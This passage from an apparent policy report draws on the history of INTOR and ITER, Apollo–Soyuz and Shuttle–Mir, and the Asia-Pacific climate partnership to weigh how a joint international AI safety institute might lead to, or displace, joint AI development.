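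Krige and Russo put most weight on the governments' determination to keep European cooperation alive, which is close to the common-cause view. Political will cannot explain everything, because six of ELDO's seven members also founded ESRO, and those six governments got working satellites from ESRO but no working rocket from ELDO. Rockets were harder to build, but Aubinière's inquiry suggests that management also made a large difference.

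CERN is a reason not to generalise from ESA. ESRO copied much of its constitution from CERN, and many of the same governments paid for both. CERN was the more successful laboratory in the 1960s, yet it has remained a physics laboratory. Its members never asked it to design power stations, and its research gave them no need to.

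## From the INTOR fusion workshops to the construction of ITER

Unlike CERN's members, the main fusion powers set up a joint study to prepare for a joint reactor. In the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR) workshop, American, Soviet, Japanese and European teams worked on a single design from 1978 to 1988. Their governments never built INTOR, but they went on to start ITER, an experimental reactor now under construction in southern France. Historians study ITER, like ESA, because it went ahead, but it helps show what a joint study contributes and how long the next step can take.

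A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. At about 150 million °C, two forms of hydrogen fuse and release energy. By the late 1970s the four programmes were each building or planning a large tokamak, and all expected to need a bigger machine afterwards to test the engineering of a power plant. According to *Starpower*, a 1987 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, that machine would cost well over $1 billion and possibly several times as much. The programmes agreed in principle that the world did not need four such machines.

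### Homework between sessions in Vienna

Early in 1978 the Soviet Union proposed that several countries build the next big tokamak together under the IAEA, and offered a site on its territory. In *Towards a Controlled Nuclear Fusion Reactor*, Pease, the head of the agency's fusion council, argued that partners could attempt a bigger step than any of them could afford alone. He hoped for a demonstration of fusion electricity in the early 1990s. His council recommended starting with a workshop to define the machine. Canada, which was not one of the four parties, looked into hosting the machine, and a study for the Government of Canada (1979) predicted a modest economic benefit.

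The steering committee first met in Vienna on 23 November 1978. Each party sent four people to Vienna several times a year to divide up the work, compare results and write the reports, according to Leiser's *Bringing together fusion research*. Experts did most of the work at their home institutions. The first phase took about 10 to 20 person-years from each party. Masayoshi Sugihara, a Japanese participant, recalls in ITER's *INTOR* that the committee gave "homework" to national teams, each with its own speciality.

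By October 1979 the teams had concluded, in a 650-page report, that construction was feasible and that the reactor could be running by about 1990 if governments expanded the supporting research at once. The Europeans and Americans put the cost at about $1.5 billion and the Japanese at $2.3 billion. These figures come from *Pre-ITER History Chronicled by Stacey* (Dean 2011), a review of the memoir by Weston Stacey, who led the American team and was the workshop's vice chair. In April 1982 the IAEA published a conceptual design for a reactor producing 600 megawatts of heat, along with a list of problems that engineers still had to solve, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma, breeding tritium fuel and repairing the machine.

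The heads of the national fusion programmes endorsed the 1979 findings but would not commit to building INTOR. According to Dean's summary, Stacey attributed this to their uncertainty about whether national reactors would serve them better, which was strongest in the United States. Physics Today reported in 1980 that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was already studying an American machine with roughly the same objectives. The Reagan administration then decided that industry should be responsible for demonstrating fusion as an energy source. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also damaged US-Soviet relations, and American and Soviet fusion scientists made no exchange visits under their bilateral agreement in 1980 or 1981, although INTOR's work continued.

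Governments therefore asked for more studies. Andrei Kukushkin, a Soviet participant, had believed that they would build INTOR, but three years in he felt that the work was repeating itself without making progress. In a survey cited by OTA, the workshop's technical staff expected that building INTOR internationally would raise its total cost by about 70 per cent and take two years longer. OTA doubted that these figures applied to other projects.

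### From the Geneva summit to a building site

The decision to go further came from heads of government. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who ran the Soviet fusion programme and had proposed INTOR, also advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics*, the historian McCray's (2014) summary of his research on ITER, reports that the Soviet foreign minister asked, at Velikhov's suggestion, to put fusion on the agenda of the November 1985 Geneva summit. Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement, as quoted in ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*, called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion but named no machine, budget or site.

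The United States insisted that its allies take part, who were already discussing a joint reactor in a separate working group that had grown out of the 1982 Versailles economic summit. Many European scientists still distrusted ITER as a political project of the two superpowers, and Europe and Japan kept working on their own next machines.

All four parties met in Vienna in March 1987 to discuss a joint design. The American plan followed INTOR's format but added full-time teams, deadlines and shared supporting research, at a cost of $150 million to $200 million over three years. Any party could then withdraw or build the reactor alone. OTA thought the plan was a workable first step because it postponed the hard questions, but warned that the design work alone would not answer them.

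*The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg, 2021) follows the project through the next two phases. From 1988 to 1990, each party sent ten people to Garching, near Munich, to produce a conceptual design. For the engineering design, which began in 1992, the negotiators needed one place for the central team. Germany, Japan and the United States all offered sites, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that a single site would be best and listed twice as many disadvantages as advantages to splitting the team. The negotiators split it across three sites anyway and gave Moscow the formal seat of the council.

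The planned reactor grew as its designers tried to satisfy everyone. In 1998 the United States left, mainly because of its budget and domestic politics. It also had less to gain than the others, since it had put a much smaller share of its fusion programme into tokamaks. Japan, in a financial crisis, asked to delay construction by three years, and Russia could not pay its full share. In 2001 the remaining partners finished a new design that halved the cost and gave up one of the main scientific aims, a plasma that would keep itself burning indefinitely.

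France, Spain and Japan then competed for the site. The European Union chose the French candidate, Cadarache, over the Spanish one and, as compensation, gave Barcelona the agency that manages Europe's contribution. European opposition to the Iraq War made the talks with Washington harder. The partners settled on Cadarache in 2005 and signed the ITER agreement in 2006. By then the United States had returned and China, South Korea and India had joined. Dean dates the start of construction "in earnest" to 2009, about 31 years after the first INTOR meeting.

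The completion date has kept moving since then. The table combines dates from Dean and McCray with two later ones. *Suspending failure* (2022), an anthropological study of the project, reports that the plan at that time was to start operation fifty years after the Geneva summit. Coconote's *ITER Fusion Project Overview* (2026), a weak source because it is a set of online notes, gives around 2036 for full startup. The milestones differ, so the comparison is rough.

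| Year of the estimate | Expected start | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 (INTOR) | about 1990 | 11 |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2014 | 2020 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 13 |
| 2026 | about 2036 | 10 |

Costs have risen too. In 2014 McCray cited estimates of €13 billion and €16 billion for the whole project. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before.

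Assembly has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that engineers had installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, and that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) notes that Russia is still a member despite EU sanctions. The agreement has so far survived a much worse breakdown in relations than the one that stopped the exchange visits in 1980.

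### What the workshop passed on

The best evidence for the stepping-stone view is that many of the same people worked on both INTOR and ITER. Velikhov proposed INTOR, persuaded Gorbachev to raise fusion at Geneva, and later chaired ITER's council. Sigeru Mori, INTOR's Japanese chairman, also sat on that council. Ken Tomabechi moved from INTOR to lead the first ITER design team, and many other INTOR participants joined him. When Russia fell behind on its tasks after the Soviet Union collapsed, its partners worked around the problem instead of enforcing the rules, which Åberg attributes partly to trust built over years of collaboration.

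The technical work also lasted. Kukushkin says that ITER's figures are not very different from INTOR's. Dean argues that without INTOR, a joint reactor would probably not have been a credible proposal at Geneva. He helped run the American fusion programme in the 1970s and clearly admires Stacey, so he is a sympathetic witness, but the claim is plausible. Each programme could have designed a reactor without INTOR, and several did, but only INTOR had produced a design that Soviet and Western engineers had agreed on. An adviser needs something like that to put a joint project before two leaders.

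Besides INTOR, the Joint European Torus (JET) helped prepare for ITER. The European Community built this large tokamak in England from 1977, and it began operating in 1983. JET gave Europe experience of paying for and managing a shared reactor, and made it easier for the Community to join ITER as a single party. As with ELDO and Ariane, some of the most relevant lessons about building jointly came from an earlier attempt to do so.

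Some of the practices that made joint study easy also made construction harder. INTOR's national teams worked in their home countries and each side covered its own costs, so little money or sensitive equipment crossed borders. The later design phases extended this arrangement to research and components. Partners earned credits, each worth $1,000 at 1989 prices, for their tasks, so they could compare contributions without paying one another.

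Members now provide 85 to 90 per cent of ITER's funding as parts they make at home. Several members want to learn how to make the same part, so factories in both Europe and South Korea have built sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma. Akko Maas, an ITER manager, told Åberg that any engineer would advise using a single manufacturer for the vessel. ITER's managers defend the system as the only one members would accept. Like ELDO's rocket project, ITER suffers from having a weak centre and many national suppliers, and an evaluation in 2015 nearly ended the project.

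In an equivalent AI institute, members would keep their models and computing clusters at home and exchange only results. If they later trained a model together under the same rule, each might insist on running part of the training on its own chips with its own engineers, which would be slower and harder to secure than using one site.

INTOR could not supply a political decision, money or a site. The 1979 report already said that construction was feasible, but the leaders' endorsement came six years later and had more to do with the Cold War than with plasma physics. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) finds more generally that every major opportunity for fusion followed an outside event, and that scientific results alone never produced a lasting rise in support. Even after Geneva, the partners took two decades to agree on who would pay and where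 to build.

The common-cause view explains the timing well, since the project advanced when leaders wanted better relations. It explains less well why they chose a fusion reactor, a choice that INTOR probably influenced. There is also slight evidence that INTOR substituted for joint construction. Governments answered a proposal to build with another round of studies, and Sugihara remembers INTOR as "a kind of safety net" for countries unsure that they could afford their own machines. But nobody has identified a government that was ready to build jointly and held back because the workshop existed, and INTOR cost too little to have used up the money for a reactor.

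### Why fusion was easier to share

Fusion suited the superpowers because practical applications were many years off, which made it what McCray calls a "fairly safe" subject for them. The US Department of Energy likewise saw little commercial risk in sharing what it called pre-competitive research. The four programmes were also at similar levels, so each side expected to learn about as much as it taught. Frontier AI, by contrast, already earns money and has military uses, and a few American and Chinese companies are well ahead of most countries that might join a common project. Those companies and their governments would give up an advantage by pooling development, which no fusion programme had to do.

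Even so, military secrecy nearly kept the United States out. Fusion experiments used powerful microwave sources and particle beams that engineers might adapt for weapons, and Pentagon officials feared that Soviet scientists would learn from working beside Western ones. OTA thought only a presidential decision could settle the dispute. INTOR had avoided the dispute by sharing designs but not hardware. An AI institute would find that distinction harder to maintain, because a detailed description of how to train a model is a large part of what a competitor needs.

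Inertial fusion, a second branch of fusion research, is a closer parallel to AI. It uses lasers or particle beams to crush a small pellet of fuel until it ignites. The physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb, so American weapons laboratories did most of the US research and classified much of it. OTA found that international collaboration was far more restricted there than in tokamak research. The same governments, pursuing the same energy source at the same time, shared tokamak research, which had fewer military uses, but guarded inertial fusion. General goodwill cannot explain that difference, so cooperation on harmless topics may not make an AI institute's members any readier to share frontier models.

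Fusion research may now be leaving its pre-competitive stage. Feore reports that on 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a plan to turn decades of public research into an industrial advantage. The plan would put rules and finance in place by 2034 for companies to build the first commercial plants. ITER's members signed their agreement before such a market was in sight, and they probably would not sign the same one today.

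The two fields differ even more in pace. An AI institute founded in 2026 that followed INTOR's timetable would begin construction of a joint project in 2057. The 31 years are not a forecast, because much of the delay in fusion was political and a group that could buy its chips would not have to invent a new kind of machine first. But a process ten times as fast would still take about three years, twice as long as the whole race between labs in Gan's scenario.

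Fusion also progressed slowly, and no rival built a reactor of that kind while the partners argued, so INTOR's design from the early 1980s was still a useful starting point years later. AI companies, by contrast, have replaced their leading models several times since 2023. An institute's staff and security rules might still be useful to a joint developer after a long negotiation, but its plans for a particular model would probably be obsolete.

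## US–Soviet space cooperation from Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station

American and Soviet human spaceflight engineers docked two spacecraft in 1975 but lost their next joint project within five years. Unlike the INTOR fusion teams, they did not keep meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They worked together again in the 1990s to build a space station. Their history is the best-documented case of joint technical work that politics interrupted and later revived.

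### From small exchanges to a joint flight

NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, met privately with Soviet counterparts in November 1959, according to the agency. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz flight, describes the first steps that followed. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters about space in early 1962, and Dryden reached an agreement with the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov that year. Kennedy also proposed a joint flight to the Moon, which never happened. The cooperation that went ahead was modest, such as Soviet help in tracking Echo II, an American communications satellite.

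The United States and the Soviet Union began serious talks about spacecraft after the first Moon landing. In October 1970 NASA engineers flew to Moscow to discuss how the two countries' future craft might dock. Diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had told them to expect little. According to Ezell and Ezell, these officials thought the Soviets would talk at length, then "break our hearts" by refusing to cooperate. Instead the two sides agreed within days to set up three joint working groups.

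The engineers had wanted a common docking standard for spacecraft that neither country had built yet. In January 1971 NASA, on instructions from Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's foreign policy adviser, proposed docking two existing craft instead, which would be quicker. According to Morgan's chronology of these events, *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, the idea appealed to Nixon and Kissinger because they wanted a highly visible sign of détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. It appealed to NASA because the agency had no crewed flights scheduled between 1974 and the Space Shuttle's first test, then planned for 1978.

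The Soviets first offered one of their Salyut space stations for the docking. In April 1972 they substituted a Soyuz capsule, because redesigning Salyut to add a second docking port would have been difficult and expensive. On 24 May Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a five-year agreement on space cooperation. It provided for a test flight in 1975 and for future crewed spacecraft that could all dock with one another.

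### Docking, air and procedures

Apollo and Soyuz each docked by pushing a probe on one craft into a socket on the other, but their probes and sockets did not match. In 1963 Caldwell Johnson, a NASA engineer, had suggested a "neuter" device, in which both craft would carry the same kind of ring and either could play the active part. In late 1971 his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, presented his own version. NASA's mechanism had four guide fingers and absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulics, while the Soviet one had three fingers and used gears, ball screws and motors.

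According to The Space Review, the teams agreed on the surfaces that had to meet, and each designed its own machinery behind them. Neither side had to use the other's hardware. The symmetry also had a political purpose. Jenks argues in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew they were building political goals into the mechanism. The two teams tested their devices together for fourteen weeks in 1973 and again in Houston in the summer of 1974, according to Ezell and Ezell.

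AI developers could cooperate in much the same way by agreeing on the form of a safety test while keeping their models private.

The air in the two cabins was harder to reconcile. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at roughly full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo would have risked the bends, because nitrogen dissolved in the blood forms bubbles when the pressure drops. NASA built a docking module to fit between the craft. It served as an airlock and held the docking mechanism (NASA, 1975). The Soviets also lowered the pressure in Soyuz while the craft were docked, which shortened the wait when moving between cabins.

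Two control centres then had to direct one flight. According to the meeting summaries in Ezell and Ezell, the working groups had agreed by early 1973 that Apollo would launch seven and a half hours after Soyuz and meet it on its 29th orbit, 225 kilometres up. They also adopted a common mathematical model of gravity and the atmosphere, so that Houston and Moscow would calculate the same paths, and began writing a plan for how the centres would work together. The crews also learned each other's languages.

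Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's Houston centre, wrote in the book's foreword that communication was a bigger problem than technology, and not necessarily because of language. NASA built spare components into its spacecraft so that a crew could switch to a spare and continue the mission if a component failed, whereas Soviet designers expected the crew to land as soon as possible. Engineers had to understand this difference before they could agree on what to do in an emergency.

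The two sides also learned to discuss failures. In June 1971, only days after the working groups first met, three cosmonauts died when their Soyuz lost its air on the way home from the first Salyut station. Some Americans feared that long spaceflight had killed them. The Soviets told NASA the real cause, with what Morgan calls unprecedented frankness. A safety institute would want its members to be equally open about accidents, and this example suggests that they can be before they fully trust each other.

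### A giveaway or a gesture

Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other's craft. Critics complained mainly that the United States was giving away technology and that the flight was mostly for show.

In a public debate in December 1977, the former astronaut Walter Cunningham said of the Apollo–Soyuz flight, "we were had!" Harrison Schmitt, who had walked on the Moon, replied that the United States had learned about Soviet spaceflight without transferring any meaningful technology. In a more general reply, Kraft wrote that NASA had already published a great deal about its systems, and that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book or visiting a factory, because it took years of small steps and many experienced people.

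Kraft's argument is less reassuring for AI, because model weights can be copied. A visiting researcher might carry away more from an AI laboratory than a visiting engineer could from a rocket factory.

The charge that the flight was symbolic is partly true, since Nixon wanted it as a display. NASA's head, James Fletcher, defended it at the time on practical grounds, saying it would keep the Apollo workforce together for the Shuttle. He also hoped it would lead to joint projects that would save both countries money. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, thought the working relationships were perhaps more significant than the hardware. Kraft counted only about 100 Americans and at most 200 Soviets who ever dealt with each other directly.

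Johnson made a more serious criticism in an April 1973 memo. The two countries had first discussed docking standards for future spacecraft, and had proposed the test flight to try them out. Once they approved the flight, Johnson complained, both "immediately discontinued" those discussions. NASA meanwhile went on designing the Shuttle. When the Americans sent new proposals that October, the Soviets promised an answer by June 1974, then postponed it until September, and then indefinitely.

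Apollo–Soyuz, the smaller and more visible project, displaced talks that were already under way. This is some of the clearest evidence for the substitute view in any of these histories, though the effect seems to have been temporary. In May 1975 the Soviets said they were willing to resume talks after the flight, and both sides did. Engineers busy meeting a launch date would also have neglected long-term planning even if their governments wanted it.

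### The break after 1975

The next project was to dock the Shuttle with a Salyut station. Delegations met in Washington in October 1976 and aimed for a first docking by 1981, but NASA would not sign a formal agreement just before a presidential election. The two governments renewed the 1972 agreement in May 1977, and working groups began exchanging technical data. The Soviets supplied details of their new station, and an American contractor listed possible joint experiments.

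Then the project stalled in Washington. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried about technology transfer, and the administration was also concerned about human rights in the Soviet Union. In September 1978 NASA told its centres that the mission was on hold indefinitely. An interagency review considered how to withdraw from the project, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended it. In April 1982 President Reagan let the whole agreement expire in protest at Soviet pressure on Poland.

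The engineers' good relations had not prevented any of this, but some of the scientific work continued. The Soviet Union had begun launching American biology experiments on its research satellites in 1975, and it launched more in December 1983, after the agreement had expired. INTOR also continued through these years. Both involved little publicity and little sensitive American hardware, whereas a Shuttle docking would have displayed NASA's newest technology on television. An AI institute might be more likely to survive a political crisis if it did low-profile research instead of high-profile projects, but it would then be working on the topics least likely to lead to joint development.

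American politicians soon wanted to restore some contact. In 1984 Congress passed, and Reagan signed, a resolution calling for a new agreement. In March 1985 Reagan was about to publicly invite the Soviets to fly a joint crewed mission, but he cut the invitation from his speech after Soviet guards in East Germany shot and killed an American officer. The two countries signed a new agreement in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. It covered 16 areas of space science and set up five joint working groups, but left out crewed flight.

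### What was left to revive

The working group on biology and medicine was the first to take up crewed flight again. At its third meeting, in December 1989, participants informally discussed flying astronauts on the Soviet station Mir and cosmonauts on the Shuttle. In July 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to exchange one astronaut and one cosmonaut, with the American doing medical and biological research on Mir for up to six months. This looks like political spillover, since specialists with a narrow scientific mandate proposed something larger and their governments accepted it when relations were good enough.

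NASA stopped all work on docking systems in the late 1970s, but the Apollo–Soyuz docking design survived because Syromyatnikov kept developing it for the Soviet shuttle Buran. He moved the guides to the inside of the ring, which made the mechanism smaller, stronger and easier to pass through. Buran flew only once, but Mir had a port with the new design. NASA engineers went to Moscow to discuss it in July 1992, and the Shuttle Atlantis used it to dock with Mir in mid-1995, almost exactly twenty years after Apollo–Soyuz.

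So the knowledge lasted because one partner had its own use for it, not because an agreement preserved it. Similarly, if a joint AI safety institute closed, its methods would be more likely to survive in countries that had built them into their national testing.

Several people from the earlier programs also worked on the later ones. Tom Stafford, who had commanded the Apollo crew, led the NASA task force that reviewed the safety and planning of the Shuttle–Mir flights. Syromyatnikov was still the leading Soviet docking specialist. Sergei Krikalev, who was aboard Mir when the Soviet Union dissolved, became the first cosmonaut to fly on the Shuttle, in 1994, and was later part of the first crew to live on the International Space Station.

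Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz legacy lives on fifty years later* (2025) goes further and argues that the 1975 flight led directly to Shuttle–Mir, which then became a stepping stone to the station. "Directly" is too strong, because a cancelled project and a lapsed agreement separated the two programmes. It is also hard to show that the earlier work saved time. The first joint docking came just over three years after the 1972 agreement, and the second came three years after the two countries announced it in June 1992. But the Shuttle and Mir were far larger and more complicated than the craft used in 1975, so the earlier work may still have saved the engineers time.

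The timing contradicts the second half of the claim. In September 1993 the two governments agreed to expand Shuttle–Mir as the first phase of a joint station. By November NASA had merged its station plan with Russia's plan for Mir-2, and in December the governments confirmed the arrangement. No Shuttle had yet docked with Mir, so the flights could not have caused the decision to build together, although they did prepare both sides to carry it out.

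The Shuttle–Mir missions were good preparation for the International Space Station. Between 1995 and 1998, Shuttles docked with Mir nine times, and seven Americans lived there. The partners argued over money. For example, the Russian company Energia wanted extra payment before NASA could use a furnace on Mir, then accepted that the contract already covered it. In 1997 the crew survived a fire, and a cargo ship hit the station and punctured one of its modules. American politicians demanded proof that Mir was safe, but the flights continued. Engineers learned how their partners handled emergencies before depending on them in the new station.

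### Why Russia joined the station

The end of the Cold War removed the obstacle that had stopped the Shuttle–Salyut mission. The technology for a joint docking had existed since 1975, and specialists on both sides had wanted to dock again. Relations were good enough for the 1991 exchange five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. But better relations alone do not explain why an exchange of two people grew into a shared station program by the end of 1993.

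Money helps explain why Russia was invited to join the space station in December 1993. NASA had been trying to build a station since Reagan ordered one in 1984, and costs had risen so much that in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had experience of long missions, capsules that could serve as lifeboats, and a partly planned successor to Mir, but it badly needed money. *US Russian cooperation in human spaceflight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) treats the invitation as the centrepiece of a wider set of space agreements with the new Russian government and private firms.

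The American government also had a security motive, because it feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. In July 1993, under American pressure, Russia agreed not to transfer rocket-engine technology to India, and the station deal followed within weeks. NASA's 1994 contract with the Russian Space Agency was worth $400 million, about $305 million of it for the Shuttle–Mir phase. This money gave Russian engineers work at home, which a purely symbolic flight would not have done.

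NASA was also short of money in the 1970s, but the Shuttle–Salyut mission still did not go ahead, so financial trouble seems to have mattered only once politics allowed cooperation. The fear about engineers was new in the 1990s and probably did most to win support outside NASA. None of these three causes came from the earlier joint work, which fits the common-cause view. But when politicians wanted a project, the two space programs already had a tested docking system and people who had worked together. This influenced which project the politicians chose and how soon it could start.

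In January 1998 fifteen governments signed the intergovernmental agreement that set the rules for the International Space Station. Each partner supplies its own modules and keeps legal control over them and its own crew members. The partners are building the station jointly, but they pool less than they would in joint AI development, because a trained model has no modules that each member could own separately.

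### Russia since 2022, and China

*Soviet/Russian-American space cooperation*, a 1997 dissertation, examined whether the partnership could continue on its own merit if the conditions that produced it changed. Cooperation on the station has survived a severe test, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In July 2026 the two countries agreed to keep running the station through 2030, two years later than the date the Russian space chief, Dmitry Bakanov, had given a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). They signed no documents, according to the Russian broadcaster Звезда's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026).

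That November NASA confirmed that astronauts and cosmonauts would keep flying in each other's spacecraft. Its spokesman saw no technical obstacle to using the station after 2030, and Bakanov had suggested in October that the station might come down in 2031 or 2032, according to Говорит Москва's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*. The partners do have technical worries, however. Turner (2026) reported in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* that worsening air leaks made astronauts shelter briefly in June 2026.

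The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the Shuttle–Salyut plan, but the International Space Station has continued despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The most likely reason is that in 1979 the two countries had only a plan to abandon, whereas they now share a working station. American modules supply much of its power and Russian ones help keep it in orbit, so neither country can easily leave. A safety institute that only exchanged findings would lack this protection, because its members would lose almost nothing by stopping.

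The station has not led to deeper cooperation between the two countries, so in Schmitter's terms the partnership is encapsulated. During the 2026 talks they discussed common technical standards for future stations that each would build separately, which is close to what their engineers were discussing in 1970.

American law makes similar cooperation with China difficult. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress attached to NASA's funding in 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Payload's *A debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes officials arguing, almost 15 years later, over whether to repeal it. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) calls for strict enforcement. A Senate version of the 2026 funding bill also limited NASA's work with China, according to DaylightGov's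 *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies*.

Supporters of the amendment share the fear of technology transfer that held up the Shuttle–Salyut mission, but the amendment restricts more cooperation. Brzezinski's objections stopped one project but not the biology experiments. A general ban on bilateral work also discourages the small exchanges that American and Soviet scientists could build on when relations improved. A similar congressional rule for AI could restrict even a government dialogue between the United States and China, although a ban on bilateral work might not cover an institute with many members.

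## Technology partnerships offered instead of binding climate commitments

Climate policy offers a more direct test of the substitute view than space or fusion. The Kyoto Protocol, a binding treaty, was already in force when the United States and Australia launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, so researchers can check whether the partnership drew governments away from the treaty, as critics feared.

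The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, required industrialised countries to bring their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Each country had its own target. Japan, for example, had to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, while Australia could let them rise by 8 per cent. China, India and South Korea ratified the Protocol but had no targets because it treated them as developing countries.

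The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol in 2001. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, refused to ratify it the following year. The Protocol took effect without either country in February 2005. Less than six months later, the United States and Australia announced the partnership with China, India, Japan and South Korea.

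### A partnership without obligations

Six countries launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership in Sydney in January 2006, and Canada joined in 2007. The six founders produced 48 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Complementing Kyoto*. The partnership's *Charter* (2006) was not legally binding and set no limits on emissions. Each member decided which activities to join and how much to contribute, and normally paid its own costs. A committee of all the members made decisions by consensus, and the US government provided the administrative staff. Any member could leave on 90 days' notice.

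Officials and companies worked together in eight task forces. Three dealt with energy supply (cleaner fossil fuels, renewable energy, and power generation and transmission), and five with aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining and steel. The task forces published handbooks on efficient technology and ran training courses. Experts from the more advanced members also visited factories in the less advanced ones and recommended improvements.

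The founders gave different accounts of how the partnership related to Kyoto. In their joint vision statement of July 2005, they promised that it would "complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". But Howard called it fairer and more effective than Kyoto (IEMA, *Surprise US China climate pact meets with scepticism*, 2005). *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu, 2019) quotes similar remarks from Ian Campbell, an Australian minister who considered Kyoto a failure, and Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, who saw technology as a "better way". Yu thinks the founders promised to complement Kyoto partly to bring in Japan, which had a Kyoto target to meet.

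The partnership also had an argument for putting technology first, based on a report by the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE). ABARE's economists accepted that governments would eventually need both research funding and measures such as emissions trading, but wanted clean technologies to be ready to use before governments adopted those measures. Rishi Sunak made a similar case for studying AI before regulating it.

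ABARE estimated that developing these technologies and spreading them worldwide could make global emissions in 2050 about 23 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. Yu, citing the political scientist Robyn Eckersley, points out that emissions would still more than double, so the climate problem would have become much worse than it was in 2006 even if the partnership had succeeded on its own terms.

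### Competitor or complement

Jeffrey McGee, a legal scholar, and Ros Taplin, an environmental researcher, were among the partnership's main academic critics. *The Asia-Pacific Partnership* (Taplin and McGee, 2010) described the partnership as an opposing model to Kyoto and at odds with the UN climate convention. *The Asia-Pacific partnership and market-liberal discourse in global climate governance* (McGee and Taplin, 2014) analysed the ideas behind the two arrangements and found that the partnership relied on markets to a degree that conflicted with the UN's emphasis on intervention and fairness between countries.

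The partnership raised a question of fairness because, unlike the UN convention, it did not give rich countries greater responsibility for acting on climate change. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and McGee (2013), in *Legitimacy in an Era of Fragmentation*, studied it alongside two other small climate forums, the Major Economies Meetings and the G8's climate talks. In a passage Yu cites, they argued that the partnership weakened the idea that developed and developing countries should have different levels of emission cuts.

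The political scientist Aynsley Kellow took the opposite view in *Is the Asia-Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?* He argued that Kyoto had already failed because important countries had not made commitments and some that joined were not delivering on theirs. He thought a small group responsible for more than half of global emissions could build understanding among the governments that mattered most. He saw the partnership as a building block for later agreements, which is close to the stepping-stone view.

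McGee and Taplin make a good case that the partnership and Kyoto rested on conflicting principles, but this does not show that the partnership reduced support for Kyoto, because governments often belong to organisations with conflicting principles. Japan, for example, took part in both the partnership and Kyoto. Its industry ministry and largest business federation liked the partnership's voluntary approach, while its environment ministry, campaigners and much of the public favoured Kyoto. By belonging to both, the government avoided having to choose between them.

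### What the partnership achieved

Money was short from the start. Australia promised A$100 million over five years, and the Bush administration asked Congress for $52 million in its 2007 budget. These were small sums for changing how half the world produced power, steel and cement. Yu finds that the shortage limited both direct support for research and the results of cheaper projects that only shared information.

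One of the more ambitious projects was a demonstration at Callide A, a coal-fired power station in Queensland. Its engineers planned to burn coal in oxygen instead of air, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture. Work began in November 2008, according to the Asia-Pacific Partnership's website. A more typical project was a centre of excellence for the cement industry. More than 1,500 researchers and engineers attended its events, but its final report listed mainly training and workshops. Nobody checked how much the companies had improved, and the organisers had not finished filling the gaps in the industry's data.

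Yu's account of these results includes no estimate of the partnership's effect on emissions. An estimate would have been hard to make because the members had set no target and many of the companies might have bought better equipment anyway.

The United States ended the partnership in 2011, leaving many projects unfinished. The encyclopaedia article *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* says it ended on 5 April with little media attention. Some projects moved to the Clean Energy Ministerial, another American initiative, which had begun in 2010 and had 24 members by the time Yu wrote. The Ministerial concentrated on helping governments write energy policies, and Yu considers it more successful because it was useful to the governments themselves.

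The partnership's working methods therefore continued after it ended, but they led to more voluntary programmes rather than binding commitments. Schmitter would call this spill-around, because no joint body gained authority.

### Australia's ratification as a test

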